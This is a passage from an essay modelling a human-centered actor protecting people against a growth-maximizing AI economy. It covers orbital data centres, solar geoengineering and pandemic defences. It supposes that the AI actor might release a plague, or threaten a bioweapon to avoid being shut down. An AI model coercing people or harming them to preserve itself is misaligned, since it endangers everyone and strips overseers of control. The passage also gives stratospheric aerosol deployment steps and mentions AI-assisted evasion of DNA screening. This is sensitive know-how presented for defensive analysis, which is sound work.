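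In space, heat can leave a machine only as radiation. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists this among the limits that better operations can't remove, since essentially all the electricity a satellite uses turns into heat. But a flat radiator at 60 °C sheds about 1,250 watts per square metre from its two sides, while a good solar panel in orbit supplies roughly 340 watts per square metre, so the radiator needs only about a quarter of the panels' area. Hotter radiators can be smaller, because the heat they shed rises with the fourth power of temperature, but the chips must then tolerate higher temperatures. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a 16-megawatt satellite that has no separate radiators. It spreads thousands of small computers across its solar panels, which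 radiate the heat.

Launching satellites takes a lot of energy, but not a prohibitive amount. An example in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) works out to about 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, burns roughly 1,100 tonnes of methane to lift about 100 tonnes. At that rate, launching a satellite uses about as much energy as its computers do in nine months. A satellite that lasted five years would collect far more energy than its launch used.

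Money is a bigger obstacle. *Orbital Data Centers* concludes that such satellites are technically feasible but not automatically competitive with data centres on the ground. For ordinary computing that serves customers on Earth, they make sense only if they are light, long-lasting and very cheap to build and launch. Parrack and Moorhouse (2026), in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, likewise argue that when and how fast this could happen depends on Starship.

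Companies have already applied to build orbital data centres on a large scale. On 25 November 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission approved part of SpaceX's plan for Starmind, a network of up to a million data centre satellites, and put off deciding the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres long and orbit 500 to 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). SpaceX plans to launch the first one in late 2027 (Open Magazine, *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer*). A smaller company, Starcloud, has applied to launch 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing (Rising, *Data Centers in Space*, 2026).

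Starship reached orbit and released satellites for the first time on 28 September 2026, and in November SpaceX caught the ship with its launch tower after an orbital flight, according to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026). SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year, but it has approval or clearance for about 145, so Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, 145 launches of 100 tonnes each would add about 0.36 gigawatts a year, or 0.6% of the power the world's data centres use now.

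Moving computing to orbit would do little about waste heat, even with the full million satellites planned. *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that they could carry 175 gigawatts of computing. That is about three times what all data centres use today, but only a ten-thousandth of the 1,900 terawatts at which waste heat would warm the Earth as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Companies are looking to orbit for its steady sunlight and to avoid crowded power grids and slow permits, not to keep the Earth cool.

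Low orbit is also too close to the Earth to solve the heat problem. A satellite whose panels convert 25% of sunlight to electricity absorbs nearly four watts for each watt of computing, and has to radiate all of it. At Starmind's altitude, the Earth fills about a quarter of the satellite's view, so nearly one of those watts reaches the Earth. This is about as much extra heat as solar panels in a bright desert would cause. In geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, the Earth fills less than 1% of the view and the problem almost disappears, but satellites are harder to launch there and signals take longer to arrive.

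Smelters and factories would be much harder to move into space than computers because they need ore, which would be extremely expensive to launch from Earth. They would have to use material from the Moon or the asteroids, and nobody has yet produced even a tonne of metal that way.

### How long people would have to wait

Avoiding waste heat mainly delays the growth of H, the human-centered company. H can keep its industry on Earth below a safe limit, as long as it can continue growing elsewhere later.

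G would also face a heat limit, but it could grow further before reaching it, because its servers can run on cooling water at 45 °C and it doesn't need crops. Suppose H stops at 3.7 watts per square metre, while G continues until the Earth begins to lose its oceans. By then, G's industry would use about 47 times as much energy as H's. That takes five and a half doublings, or about 13 years at a doubling time of 2.3 years. If H hadn't found anywhere else to grow, it would have about 2% of G's industry. This is a far greater loss than in the earlier examples, where a one-year delay reduced H's relative size by about a quarter.

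But G would keep that lead only if it could extend it into space. If both companies already had lunar factories that could make everything they needed, those factories would soon outgrow anything on Earth, and G's larger industry on Earth would hardly matter. If the lunar factories still depended on chips and machines from Earth, G could send up to 47 times as much equipment as H and would keep much of its lead. So the length of the delay depends mainly on how soon industry in space can support itself. Chip making will probably be one of the last industries to move because it needs so much purified water, filtered air and specialized equipment.

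H can shorten the delay by starting to build industry in space early. Suppose H's industry in space is a fraction f of its industry on Earth when the latter reaches the limit. Suppose also that both have been doubling at the same rate, and that the industry in space can keep doubling at that rate on its own. In the long run, H will be log₂(1 + 1/f) doublings behind where it would have been without the limit. If f is one thousandth, that is ten doublings, or 23 years at a doubling time of 2.3 years. If f is one eighth, it is just over three doublings, or seven years. With monthly doublings, these delays would be ten months and three months. Greenblatt's guess that sparing the oceans would slow growth by much less than a year, and that protecting people would be cheap, is therefore easier to believe if industry doubles very quickly or is already well established in space. But very fast growth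 would leave H little time to establish industry in space before reaching the limit.

H could avoid falling behind if G had to obey the same limit. If only H stopped, it would gain little time, because even if H used no energy at all, a G of the same size would reach any given level of heat just one doubling later. H could gain a little more time by reflecting some sunlight away, but G could use up that time too.

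An agreement on heat would at least be easy to check. Governments took years to trace illegal CFC production in China, but any country with a satellite could detect the infrared radiation from a terawatt of industry. G might sign such an agreement while H was still strong enough to enforce it, particularly if both could soon move into space. Once G was much larger, H could still measure G's heat but could no longer limit it.

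## Solar geoengineering: cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight

H, the human-centered company, could cool the Earth without the agreement of G, the growth maximizer, by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. By most estimates, it would cost a few hundredths of 1% of world output for each degree of cooling, which makes it the strongest candidate for a cheap way to keep the planet habitable.

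### How stratospheric aerosol injection would work

Rain washes particles out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which starts about 8 kilometres up near the poles and nearly 20 in the tropics, particles last for one to two years. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs*, worked out how to get them there.

1. A specially built aircraft takes off with 25 tonnes of molten sulfur and climbs for two hours to about 20 kilometres.
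2. It burns the sulfur over the next hour, which produces twice that weight of sulfur dioxide, and returns to its base.
3. Over the following weeks, the gas turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid.
4. Winds spread the droplets across the hemisphere within a few months. Few of them cross the equator, so the aircraft need to fly at several latitudes, such as 15 and 30 degrees north and south.
5. The droplets scatter some sunlight back into space until they sink and rain removes them. The flights therefore have to continue for as long as people want the cooling.

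Smith and Wagner concluded that no existing aircraft could do this job. Business jets can't get above about 16 kilometres, and fighters can reach 20 but can't stay there. The aircraft they designed would weigh about as much as a medium-sized airliner but have twice the wing area and four engines instead of two. Later research found that ordinary commercial jets could be used, according to Scientific American's *Solar Geoengineering Is Possible with Existing Aircraft, Study Finds*. But those jets can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles fall out sooner and cool the planet less.

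The best evidence that the method would work comes from volcanoes. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put roughly 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and by the middle of 1992 the world was 0.3 to 0.5 °C cooler. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a review by Britain's science academy, estimates that 8 to 16 million tonnes every year would cool the world by 1 °C. Adding as much as Pinatubo did every year would have a larger effect than the single eruption because the oceans would have time to cool. Cooling the world by 1 °C would take about 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, which is nearly three times the number that take off from Heathrow.

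### What it would cost

Smith and Wagner's programme starts with eight aircraft. After 15 years it has 95, which make 60,000 flights a year and keep the world 0.3 °C cooler than it would otherwise be. Smith and Wagner estimate that the programme would cost about $3.5 billion before the first flight and an average of $2.25 billion a year afterwards, or about $1,400 per tonne of sulfur dioxide. Monitoring the effects could more than double the annual cost.

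Smith's *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (2020) estimates that larger programmes would cost about $18 billion a year per degree of cooling, or roughly 0.02% of today's world output after adjusting for inflation. *Counter-Geoengineering* (2024) cites an estimate that cutting the world's net greenhouse gas emissions to zero would cost $4 trillion a year.

Estimates of the cost of solar geoengineering have risen over time. In 1997, the physicist Edward Teller wrote that blocking 1% of sunlight would cost $100 million to $1 billion a year, according to the climate news site Heatmap. *Re-examining the cost of stratospheric aerosol injection* reports that published estimates tend to be too optimistic, and that reflecting 2 watts per square metre could cost as much as $100 billion a year. Even that would be less than 0.1% of world output. By comparison, the United States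 spends 0.5 to 1% of its output on clean air.

### How much industrial heat a shield could offset

Most research on solar geoengineering concerns warming from greenhouse gases, but reflecting sunlight would also offset waste heat. The Earth absorbs 238 watts of sunlight per square metre, so offsetting industry that releases Q watts per square metre requires a shield that reflects Q/238 of that sunlight. In five climate models compared by the Royal Society, 20 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year reflected between 0.8 and 2 watts per square metre, or 0.04 to 0.1 watts per square metre for each million tonnes. The table applies those rates to different amounts of industry.

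| World energy use, terawatts | Waste heat, W/m² | Share of absorbed sunlight to reflect | Sulfur dioxide a year, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (today) | 0.04 | 0.02% | 0.4 to 1 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 4 to 10 |
| 1,900 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 37 to 93 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 8% | 200 to 500 |
| 121,000 | 238 | 100% | no amount is enough |

The figures in the last column are too low for the bigger shields because releasing more gas makes the droplets larger. Larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and sink faster. This starts to matter somewhere above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. A shield of 20 million tonnes could offset the waste heat from 400 to 1,000 terawatts, 20 to 50 times what the world uses now. But greenhouse gases already add about 2.7 watts per square metre, after subtracting the cooling effect of other air pollution, so a shield of that size couldn't fully offset today's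 warming, let alone any extra heat from industry.

Suppose that greenhouse warming is no longer a problem and that people can tolerate 3.7 watts per square metre of waste heat. A 20-million-tonne shield would raise that limit to between 4.5 and 5.7 watts per square metre. Industry would use up the increase in 8 to 17 months if it doubled every 2.3 years, or in 9 to 19 days if it doubled every month.

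Better particles would help only temporarily. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026) sets a target of 2.5 watts per square metre of cooling from 10 million tonnes of particles a year, which about 500 aircraft could deliver for a few dollars per kilogram. Per tonne, those particles would be at least two and a half times as effective as sulfur dioxide. But even a tenfold improvement would cover only a little over three doublings of the cooling needed.

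Cost would hardly be an obstacle. At $1,400 a tonne, offsetting 3.7 watts per square metre would cost roughly $50 to 130 billion a year, or at most about 0.001% of output if output had grown as fast as energy use. H could pay for all of this even if G were tens of thousands of times larger than H, whereas cleaning up G's smoke, at 2% of G's output, would take all of H's output once G was fifty times larger.

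The shield would fail for physical reasons instead. If industry released 10,000 terawatts of heat, the shield would have to reflect a twelfth of the sunlight that now warms the Earth, which would require at least 13 times as much sulfur dioxide every year as the Pinatubo eruption released. At 121,000 terawatts, industry would heat the planet as much as the Sun does now, and blocking all sunlight would only just offset that heat. Energy use would reach this level in about 29 years if it doubled every 2.3 years from today's level.

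### What a shield doesn't fix

Reflecting sunlight does not reduce carbon dioxide, which dissolves in seawater and makes it more acidic. This is a serious objection in a world that still burns coal, but less so in one that runs on fusion or solar power. A shield also would not remove smoke from the air or stop G from covering farmland with solar panels. The sulfur eventually comes down, although 10 million tonnes a year would be small compared with the roughly 70 million that people already release into the lower atmosphere.

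Rainfall is harder to control than temperature. Sunlight drives evaporation, so dimming it reduces rain by more than the same cooling from lower greenhouse gas levels would. After Pinatubo erupted, less rain fell over land and rivers carried less water. In models, tropical rain also shifts greatly if aircraft release the particles only near the equator or in only one hemisphere, so a carelessly designed shield could cause droughts. The Royal Society says that even with a well-designed shield, it is uncertain which regions would be worse off.

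Crops need light as well as suitable temperatures. In *Estimating global agricultural effects of geoengineering using volcanic eruptions* (2018), Proctor and colleagues used harvest records from the years around the Pinatubo eruption and an earlier one in Mexico. They estimated that the harm to crops from dimmer light under solar geoengineering would roughly cancel the benefit of cooler weather.

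Waste heat poses a problem that greenhouse gases don't, because it is concentrated where the machines are. If industry using 1,900 terawatts occupied 5% of the world's land, it would release about 255 watts per square metre there, about as much as the Earth absorbs from the Sun on average. Winds would carry much of this heat away, but a shield that offset the average global warming would still leave the industrial regions too hot and make other places colder.

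### Termination shock

A shield offsets warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. If the flights stopped, the particles would fall out within a couple of years and the offset warming would return, more than half of it in the first decade. Researchers call this termination shock. If a shield had been offsetting 2 °C, the world would warm by more than 1 °C in ten years, nearly four times as fast as it is warming now. Many plants and animals couldn't adapt or move that quickly, and farmers would struggle.

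This gives H's enemies a target. The aircraft are large, fly predictable routes and, as Smith and Wagner point out, would be impossible to keep secret. Each costs about $100 million, while a Patriot missile that can reach 20 kilometres costs around $4 million. G could use the threat of attack alone to demand land or energy. The longer the shield had been running and the more industry had grown behind it, the more G could demand.

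The usual reply is that a shield is cheap to rebuild. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (2018), Parker and Irvine argued that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept spare equipment, it should survive all but the most extreme disasters. Scaled up, Smith and Wagner's figures imply that 1 °C of cooling would take about 250 to 500 aircraft. H could buy a complete spare fleet for $25 to $50 billion, a tiny fraction of the $200 trillion it owns in the earlier examples. It would also have time to act, because if the particles last a year on average, 78% would remain three months after spraying stopped and 61% after six.

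Spare aircraft protect well against an accident, a strike or a single attack, but less well against G, which could keep shooting them down for a twenty-fifth of what they cost to replace. They would also be of little use after a war or plague that left nobody able to fly them, and the survivors would then face rapid warming as well. H would need to deter attacks on the shield, as countries now deter attacks on their cities, and could probably do so while it owned half of the world's machines.

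### Who controls the thermostat

Solar geoengineering is so cheap that whichever actor wants the most cooling can set the temperature for everyone else. Economists call this the free-driver problem. It is the opposite of the usual problem with shared goods such as clean air, where countries leave the costs to one another. When Smith and Wagner wrote, about 50 countries had military budgets above $3 billion, more than the programme they described would cost in an average year, excluding monitoring costs.

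Probably far fewer states could actually deploy stratospheric aerosols. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) found that only ten states could build and run the aircraft for a programme that cools the world by 1 °C by mid-century. They also found that only the United States and China could continue if other countries strongly objected. In a world divided between H and G, both owners could presumably continue despite such objections.

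The free-driver problem partly helps H, because H can start a shield alone, whereas protecting the ozone layer took nearly every government. But anyone who dislikes the result can try to undo it, which is called counter-geoengineering. One method would be to release a strong greenhouse gas, such as the refrigerant HFC-134a. To cancel 1 watt per square metre of cooling, G would have to release about 110 million tonnes of it and then add about 8 million tonnes a year. At $5 a kilogram, the first batch would cost around $550 billion, compared with $14 to 35 billion a year for the cooling it cancelled. Shooting down the aircraft would cost G much less.

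G's reasons for objecting would depend on where it got its power. If it used fusion, dimmer sunlight would have almost no effect on its supply. If it had covered the world's farmland with solar panels that produced 480 terawatts, a shield that reflected 1.6% of sunlight would reduce its output by about 7.5 terawatts, more than a third of what the world uses today. Mirrored solar plants would lose a far larger share of their output, because they have to focus direct sunlight and the shield's particles scatter much of the light they let through. After Pinatubo erupted, peak output from such plants in California fell by up to 20%, though total sunlight had fallen by less than 3%. H could offer to pay for the lost power, but the payments would increase as G built more solar farms.

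Ordinary countries are more likely to come into conflict over bad weather. Rainfall varies so much from year to year that it could take decades to tell how a shield had affected a particular region. If a country's harvest failed, its government might blame the shield, and nobody could prove the government wrong.

### Companies, research and bans in 2025 and 2026

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, is already preparing to sell this kind of cooling and has raised $75 million since 2023. In May 2026 it revealed that its particles are made of amorphous silica, a form of silicon dioxide that isn't known to harm people at low doses, and measure half a thousandth of a millimetre across. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) reports that the company once told investors it could be operating worldwide by 2035, with revenue of about $1.5 billion a year. Stardust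 says that pitch is out of date. Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, a campaign group's publication, says that Stardust intended to start releasing particles from aircraft in 2026.

Critics object to a company judging the safety of its own product. Smith and Wagner had already argued that profit should play no part in deciding whether to cool the planet. A firm paid by the tonne would have a reason to recommend more particles and would lose its income if the world no longer needed them.

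Public money is going into research instead of deployment. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £57 million, about as much as Stardust has raised, on 26 projects between 2026 and 2029. These include computer models, work on ethics and a few small outdoor experiments. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) sets out 45 research activities and notes that after six decades nobody knows whether the world could ever use aerosol injection responsibly.

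Outdoor tests have often met resistance. In 2024, Harvard researchers abandoned a plan to release chalk-like particles from a balloon, after opposition from Indigenous and environmental groups had stopped a test flight in Sweden. The start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulfur dioxide without asking permission and sold "cooling credits". Mexico responded by announcing that it would ban the practice. According to *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026), the company told US regulators that it had released about a tenth of a tonne in total. Cooling the world by 1 °C would take at least 80 million times that amount each year.

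Tennessee and Florida have banned the deployment of solar geoengineering, partly because some people confuse it with "chemtrails", poisons that aircraft secretly spray according to an unfounded theory. Hundreds of researchers have signed a proposal for an international Non-Use Agreement, which would also end public funding for research. African environment ministers have called for a similar agreement, but governments at the UN's environment assembly in 2024 couldn't even agree on a resolution to study the subject. A 1977 treaty forbids its members to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another, but doesn't bind companies directly.

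Scientific opinion may be shifting. In October 2026, more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the summit as the field's hesitant debut. Lazard warns in *Planetary Power* (2026) that states and companies increasingly pursue the technology to gain an advantage over rivals, while regulation lags.

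H couldn't safely put off this work until it needed a shield. Smith and Wagner allowed seven years to develop the aircraft, though a crash programme could shorten that by several years. In seven years, industry that doubled every 2.3 years would grow eightfold.

### Sunshades and other ways to cool the planet

Ships could spray sea salt into low clouds to make them brighter. The particles would last only days, so 1 °C of cooling might take 27,000 sprayers running day and night. Nobody yet knows how much the clouds would brighten. Researchers in Australia have been testing the idea over the Great Barrier Reef. White roofs can cool a city but cover too little area to cool the planet. Thinning the high, wispy clouds that trap heat might work in principle, but scientists understand it poorly.

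A sunshade in space would avoid most of the drawbacks of particles in the air. It could sit between the Earth and the Sun, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and wouldn't affect the ozone layer or need constant topping up. To block 1.6% of sunlight, it would need an area of at least two million square kilometres, about the size of Mexico. Even at five grams per square metre, it would weigh ten million tonnes, or 100,000 Starship loads, not counting the fuel to move it from low orbit to its final position. The Royal Society cites an estimate of $1 to 20 trillion for space mirrors. With $200 trillion, H could afford that, but it would spend up to a tenth of its wealth at the start of a race with G.

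Factories on the Moon could make a sunshade much cheaper, and G might help build it for the electricity. A shade made of solar panels that turned a quarter of the light into electricity would supply about 670 terawatts, over thirty times what the world uses now, without warming the Earth. But G would have no reason to stop adding panels once the Earth was cool enough for people, so H would need a way to make it stop before crops failed.

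## Engineered pathogens: what it costs to protect people

Heat and dirty air harm machines a little, but germs can't make them ill. As Christiano warned, G, the growth maximizer, could therefore release a plague with little harm to itself once it no longer needed people. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, host Rob Wiblin pointed out that merely threatening to use a biological weapon would give an AI a strong bargaining position against anyone who wanted to shut it down. His guest Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, replied that good defences would make such weapons less attractive. So H, the human-centered company, could benefit from its defences even if it never had to use them.

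H would have to spend far more on defence than G would on attack. After September 2001, the US government spent more than $1 billion on over 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine. That was only a few dollars per American, but the vaccine protected them against only one disease. Snyder-Beattie says an attack could cost a tiny fraction of that, and finds it hard to think of another area of national security where the costs are so lopsided.

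An expensive defence can still work. Walls and good filters stop germs, whereas for decades no country could stop a nuclear missile at any price. Snyder-Beattie imagines ten people in ten connected boxes and an attacker who infects the first person. The defender may be unable to save that person but can protect the other nine by blocking the connections.

### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

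Whether attack or defence has the advantage can depend on how much both sides spend. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is almost useless because attackers can go round it, so doubling its length makes it far more than twice as effective.

They found the same pattern in a simple model of cyberattacks. A defender's software has N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and fixes D, and the attacker can use only those that the defender missed. On average, that leaves

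A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. With ten flaws in total, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and none if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and show that four conditions together are enough to produce it:

1. Full protection at any one point defeats an attack there.
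2. With enough money, the defender can fully protect every point.
3. With less money, the defender leaves gaps that the attacker can exploit.
4. The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, but does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, but the conditions seem to fit physical barriers fairly well. The points to protect are people and the buildings they live in, and their number doesn't rise when G spends more. If a respirator or a filtered room stops every germ, H can eventually protect everyone, and its costs then stay fixed however large G becomes. H may not need to protect every person, because a few infections won't start an epidemic if nearly everyone else has protection.

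Vaccines are more like missile defence, where Garfinkel and Dafoe expect extra spending on both sides to keep helping the attacker. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles and the defender fires D interceptors, spread evenly among them. If each interceptor hits with probability P, and each missile that gets through hits its target with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

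Suppose each new pathogen requires its own vaccine, and H has a 90% chance of producing each vaccine in time. If the number of pathogens doubles, the average number of failures doubles too, even if H doubles its vaccine programme to keep the chance at 90%. H therefore needs defences that work against any pathogen, including ones nobody has thought of.

### Respirators

In *The Four Pillars*, Snyder-Beattie proposes a plan for such defences that combines protective equipment, protected buildings, early detection and fast medical treatments. The plan concentrates on airborne infection because it is the hardest kind to block. Rich countries have largely stopped diseases that spread through water, but respiratory diseases still cause pandemics there. The table gives the plan's estimates for equipment that someone uses for six months. A protection factor of 100 means that 1% of particles get through.

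| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05 to $0.10 | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Reusable rubber-like (elastomeric) respirator | 100 to 1,000 or more | $20 to $80 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000 to $10,000 | $50 to $100 |

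Elastomeric respirators offer the best value. They last ten to twenty years in storage, and their filters work for six months. If two people each wear one that also filters exhaled air, the combined protection factor is 10,000, which Snyder-Beattie thinks would stop even measles.

The 540 million disposable N95 masks in the US national stockpile in 2022 would have lasted the country's 50 million essential workers about ten days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. *The Four Pillars* estimates that 12 to 45 million Americans would have to leave home to keep power, water and hospitals running. It proposes stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or about $17 each. That is below today's usual price, but some overseas manufacturers say they can make them for under $5.

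Coverage matters more than quality once a disease is spreading. Suppose that each infected person would normally infect 15 others, roughly as with measles, and that a fraction p of people wear respirators with a protection factor of 100 in both directions. If people mix at random and never take their respirators off around others, each case leads on average to

15 × (1 − p + p/10,000)

new ones. The epidemic shrinks only if this is below one, which requires 93% of people to wear a respirator. With masks that have a protection factor of only 10, the figure is 94%. So H would gain much more by reaching the last tenth of its people than by buying better equipment. The plan in *The Four Pillars* gets round this by having everyone else stay at home, which works only as long as they have food and the pathogen can't reach them there.

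### Filters and ultraviolet light

People have to take their respirators off to eat and sleep, so they also need clean air indoors. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet lamps work very well in laboratories, but the evidence from real buildings is much weaker.

The largest trial of portable filters took place in 91 English care homes with 1,158 residents between 2021 and 2024. Researchers gave 47 of the homes high-efficiency filters for a winter. According to the University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes*, residents there had as many infections as those in the other homes. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* said the trial had mostly tested filters that were too small, on their lowest setting or switched off. Homes counted as compliant if they ran the filters at least 20% of the time. Two of the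 critics calculated that the filters cleaned each room's air once or twice an hour, while US health officials recommend five times.

The critics are probably right that the trial provides little evidence about what a powerful filter can do. But H would have to protect people, some of whom dislike noise or worry about the electricity bill, as one resident in the trial did.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care*, by Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, reports a trial of ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers switched the lamps on and off in six-week periods over about two years. Infections were 9% lower with the lamps on, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. An analysis added afterwards found a clearer reduction of 12%. The trial was designed to detect a 50% reduction, so it could have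 missed a small benefit but probably not a large one. The lamps also could not kill germs in bedrooms.

Newer lamps produce far-UVC, a shorter wavelength that is safe for people within set exposure limits. In a Danish trial, a care home with these lamps in its common rooms had 88% fewer hospital-treated infections than ten homes without them (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026, *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*). But another home, which also had lamps in the bedrooms, had only 31% fewer, and that difference may have been due to chance. More lamps shouldn't have worked less well, so other differences between the homes probably explain much of the result. The researchers, who call their findings preliminary, didn't assign the homes at random, and one of the listed affiliations is the company that makes the lamps.

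Better evidence may come from France, where researchers put 848 ultraviolet devices in 12 nursing homes and secretly blocked the light in some of them. The trial's protocol, *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices*, scheduled the last period to end in April 2026. Companies have little reason to pay for such trials themselves because, as Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains, a successful result would help every rival lamp maker as much as the one that paid.

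In an emergency, people might be able to protect their homes with what they already have. *The Four Pillars* suggests making filters from household insulation and using a furnace fan to push air through them, so that air leaks out of the house rather than in. The aim is for ordinary people to cut the number of germs in a building at least a thousandfold within two weeks. Snyder-Beattie calls the idea speculative and estimates that developing and testing it would cost $5 to 10 million a year.

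### Early warning, vaccines and checks on DNA orders

None of this helps people who don't know they need it. HIV spread for decades before doctors noticed it, and an airborne disease with equally slow symptoms could infect most of the world before anyone was alarmed. Testing sewage can give an early warning. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered nearly a million children an extra vaccine dose, and no case of paralysis followed. The officials were looking for a known virus, but sequencing all the genetic material in a sample could also reveal an unfamiliar one.

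*The Four Pillars* proposes a system meant to detect any new pathogen at least a month before most people catch it. If infections double every three days, they grow from 0.1% of the population to about half in nine doublings, or 27 days. The system would therefore have to detect the pathogen by the time about one person in a thousand had been infected. Snyder-Beattie estimates that a first version would cost less than $100 million a year.

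Even very fast vaccines would come too late to replace respirators. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine fund, wants to reduce this to 100 days. If infections doubled every three days, an unchecked disease could spread from one person to everyone on Earth in about 100 days. If vaccine work began only when one person in a thousand had been infected, a 100-day vaccine would arrive more than two months after half the population had caught the disease. Respirators and closed doors would have to slow the spread in the meantime.

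Prevention is cheaper where it works. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity, mostly with software. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could help dangerous orders get past this software, after working with screening companies to fix most of the problem. Screening can stop a terrorist who has to buy DNA, but it would do little against G, which could own the machines that make DNA.

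### The bill compared with Covid

The costs of protecting eight billion people differ enormously between the layers. Portable air filters for England's care homes would cost an estimated £30 million a year, according to the University of Bristol. That is less than £100 per resident, so $100 a year is a reasonable guess for cleaning the air around one person.

| Layer, for the whole world | Rough cost per year |
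|---|---|
| Air cleaning at $100 per person | $800 billion |
| A $50 respirator for everyone, replaced every ten years | $40 billion |
| Faster vaccines, from CEPI's $3.5 billion five-year plan | $0.7 billion |
| Early warning by sequencing, first version | $0.1 billion |

The total is about $840 billion a year, or 0.7% of world output, which is close to what the United States has spent on controlling air pollution. Nearly all of it goes to air cleaning, the layer of protection with the most disappointing trial results.

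The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that Covid would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024. That sum, which puts no value on the millions of lives lost, would pay for all four layers for sixteen years. Snyder-Beattie cites a Center for Global Development estimate that the chance of a pandemic at least as bad as Covid within 25 years is about 50%, which implies an average loss of at least $380 billion a year. Respirators, vaccines and early warning would pay for themselves if they prevented 11% of that loss. Air cleaning everywhere would cost more than the output it saved, but it might also reduce flu and deaths from smoke.

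Governments spend much less than this. The US national stockpile, which holds medicines and vaccines as well as masks, gets about $1 billion a year. In 2022, the World Bank and the WHO estimated that the world needed to spend about $31 billion a year preparing for pandemics and was spending about $10 billion less than that.

H could easily afford all four layers. In the earlier examples it had $200 trillion and earned 30% a year, so the annual cost of $840 billion would be 1.4% of its first year's income. H could set aside a $2.8 trillion endowment to cover this cost and would end up only 1.4% smaller than G. The difficulty is that H has to buy the equipment before the attack, and the equipment has to work.

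### Mirror bacteria

Respirators can protect people but not crops, so the hardest case for H would be an organism that attacked people, crops, and wild plants and animals at the same time. Scientists have recently identified an organism that might do this.

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed parts. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but it might become possible in 10 to 30 years (Glickstein 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*). In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned against trying in *Science*. They also published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

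Their main worry is that immune systems, which recognize germs partly by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice or destroy germs whose molecules are reversed. This could be true of animals and plants as well as people. Viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check couldn't attack mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to everyone on Earth losing much of their immune system and catching infections from soil and dust instead of from other people.

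Mirror bacteria may be less dangerous than the worst case suggests. They could use only some of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on, and they would adapt more slowly because they couldn't swap genes with ordinary bacteria. Snyder-Beattie expects them to be present almost everywhere, but only in tiny amounts. He puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic at more than 10% but probably not more than 80%.

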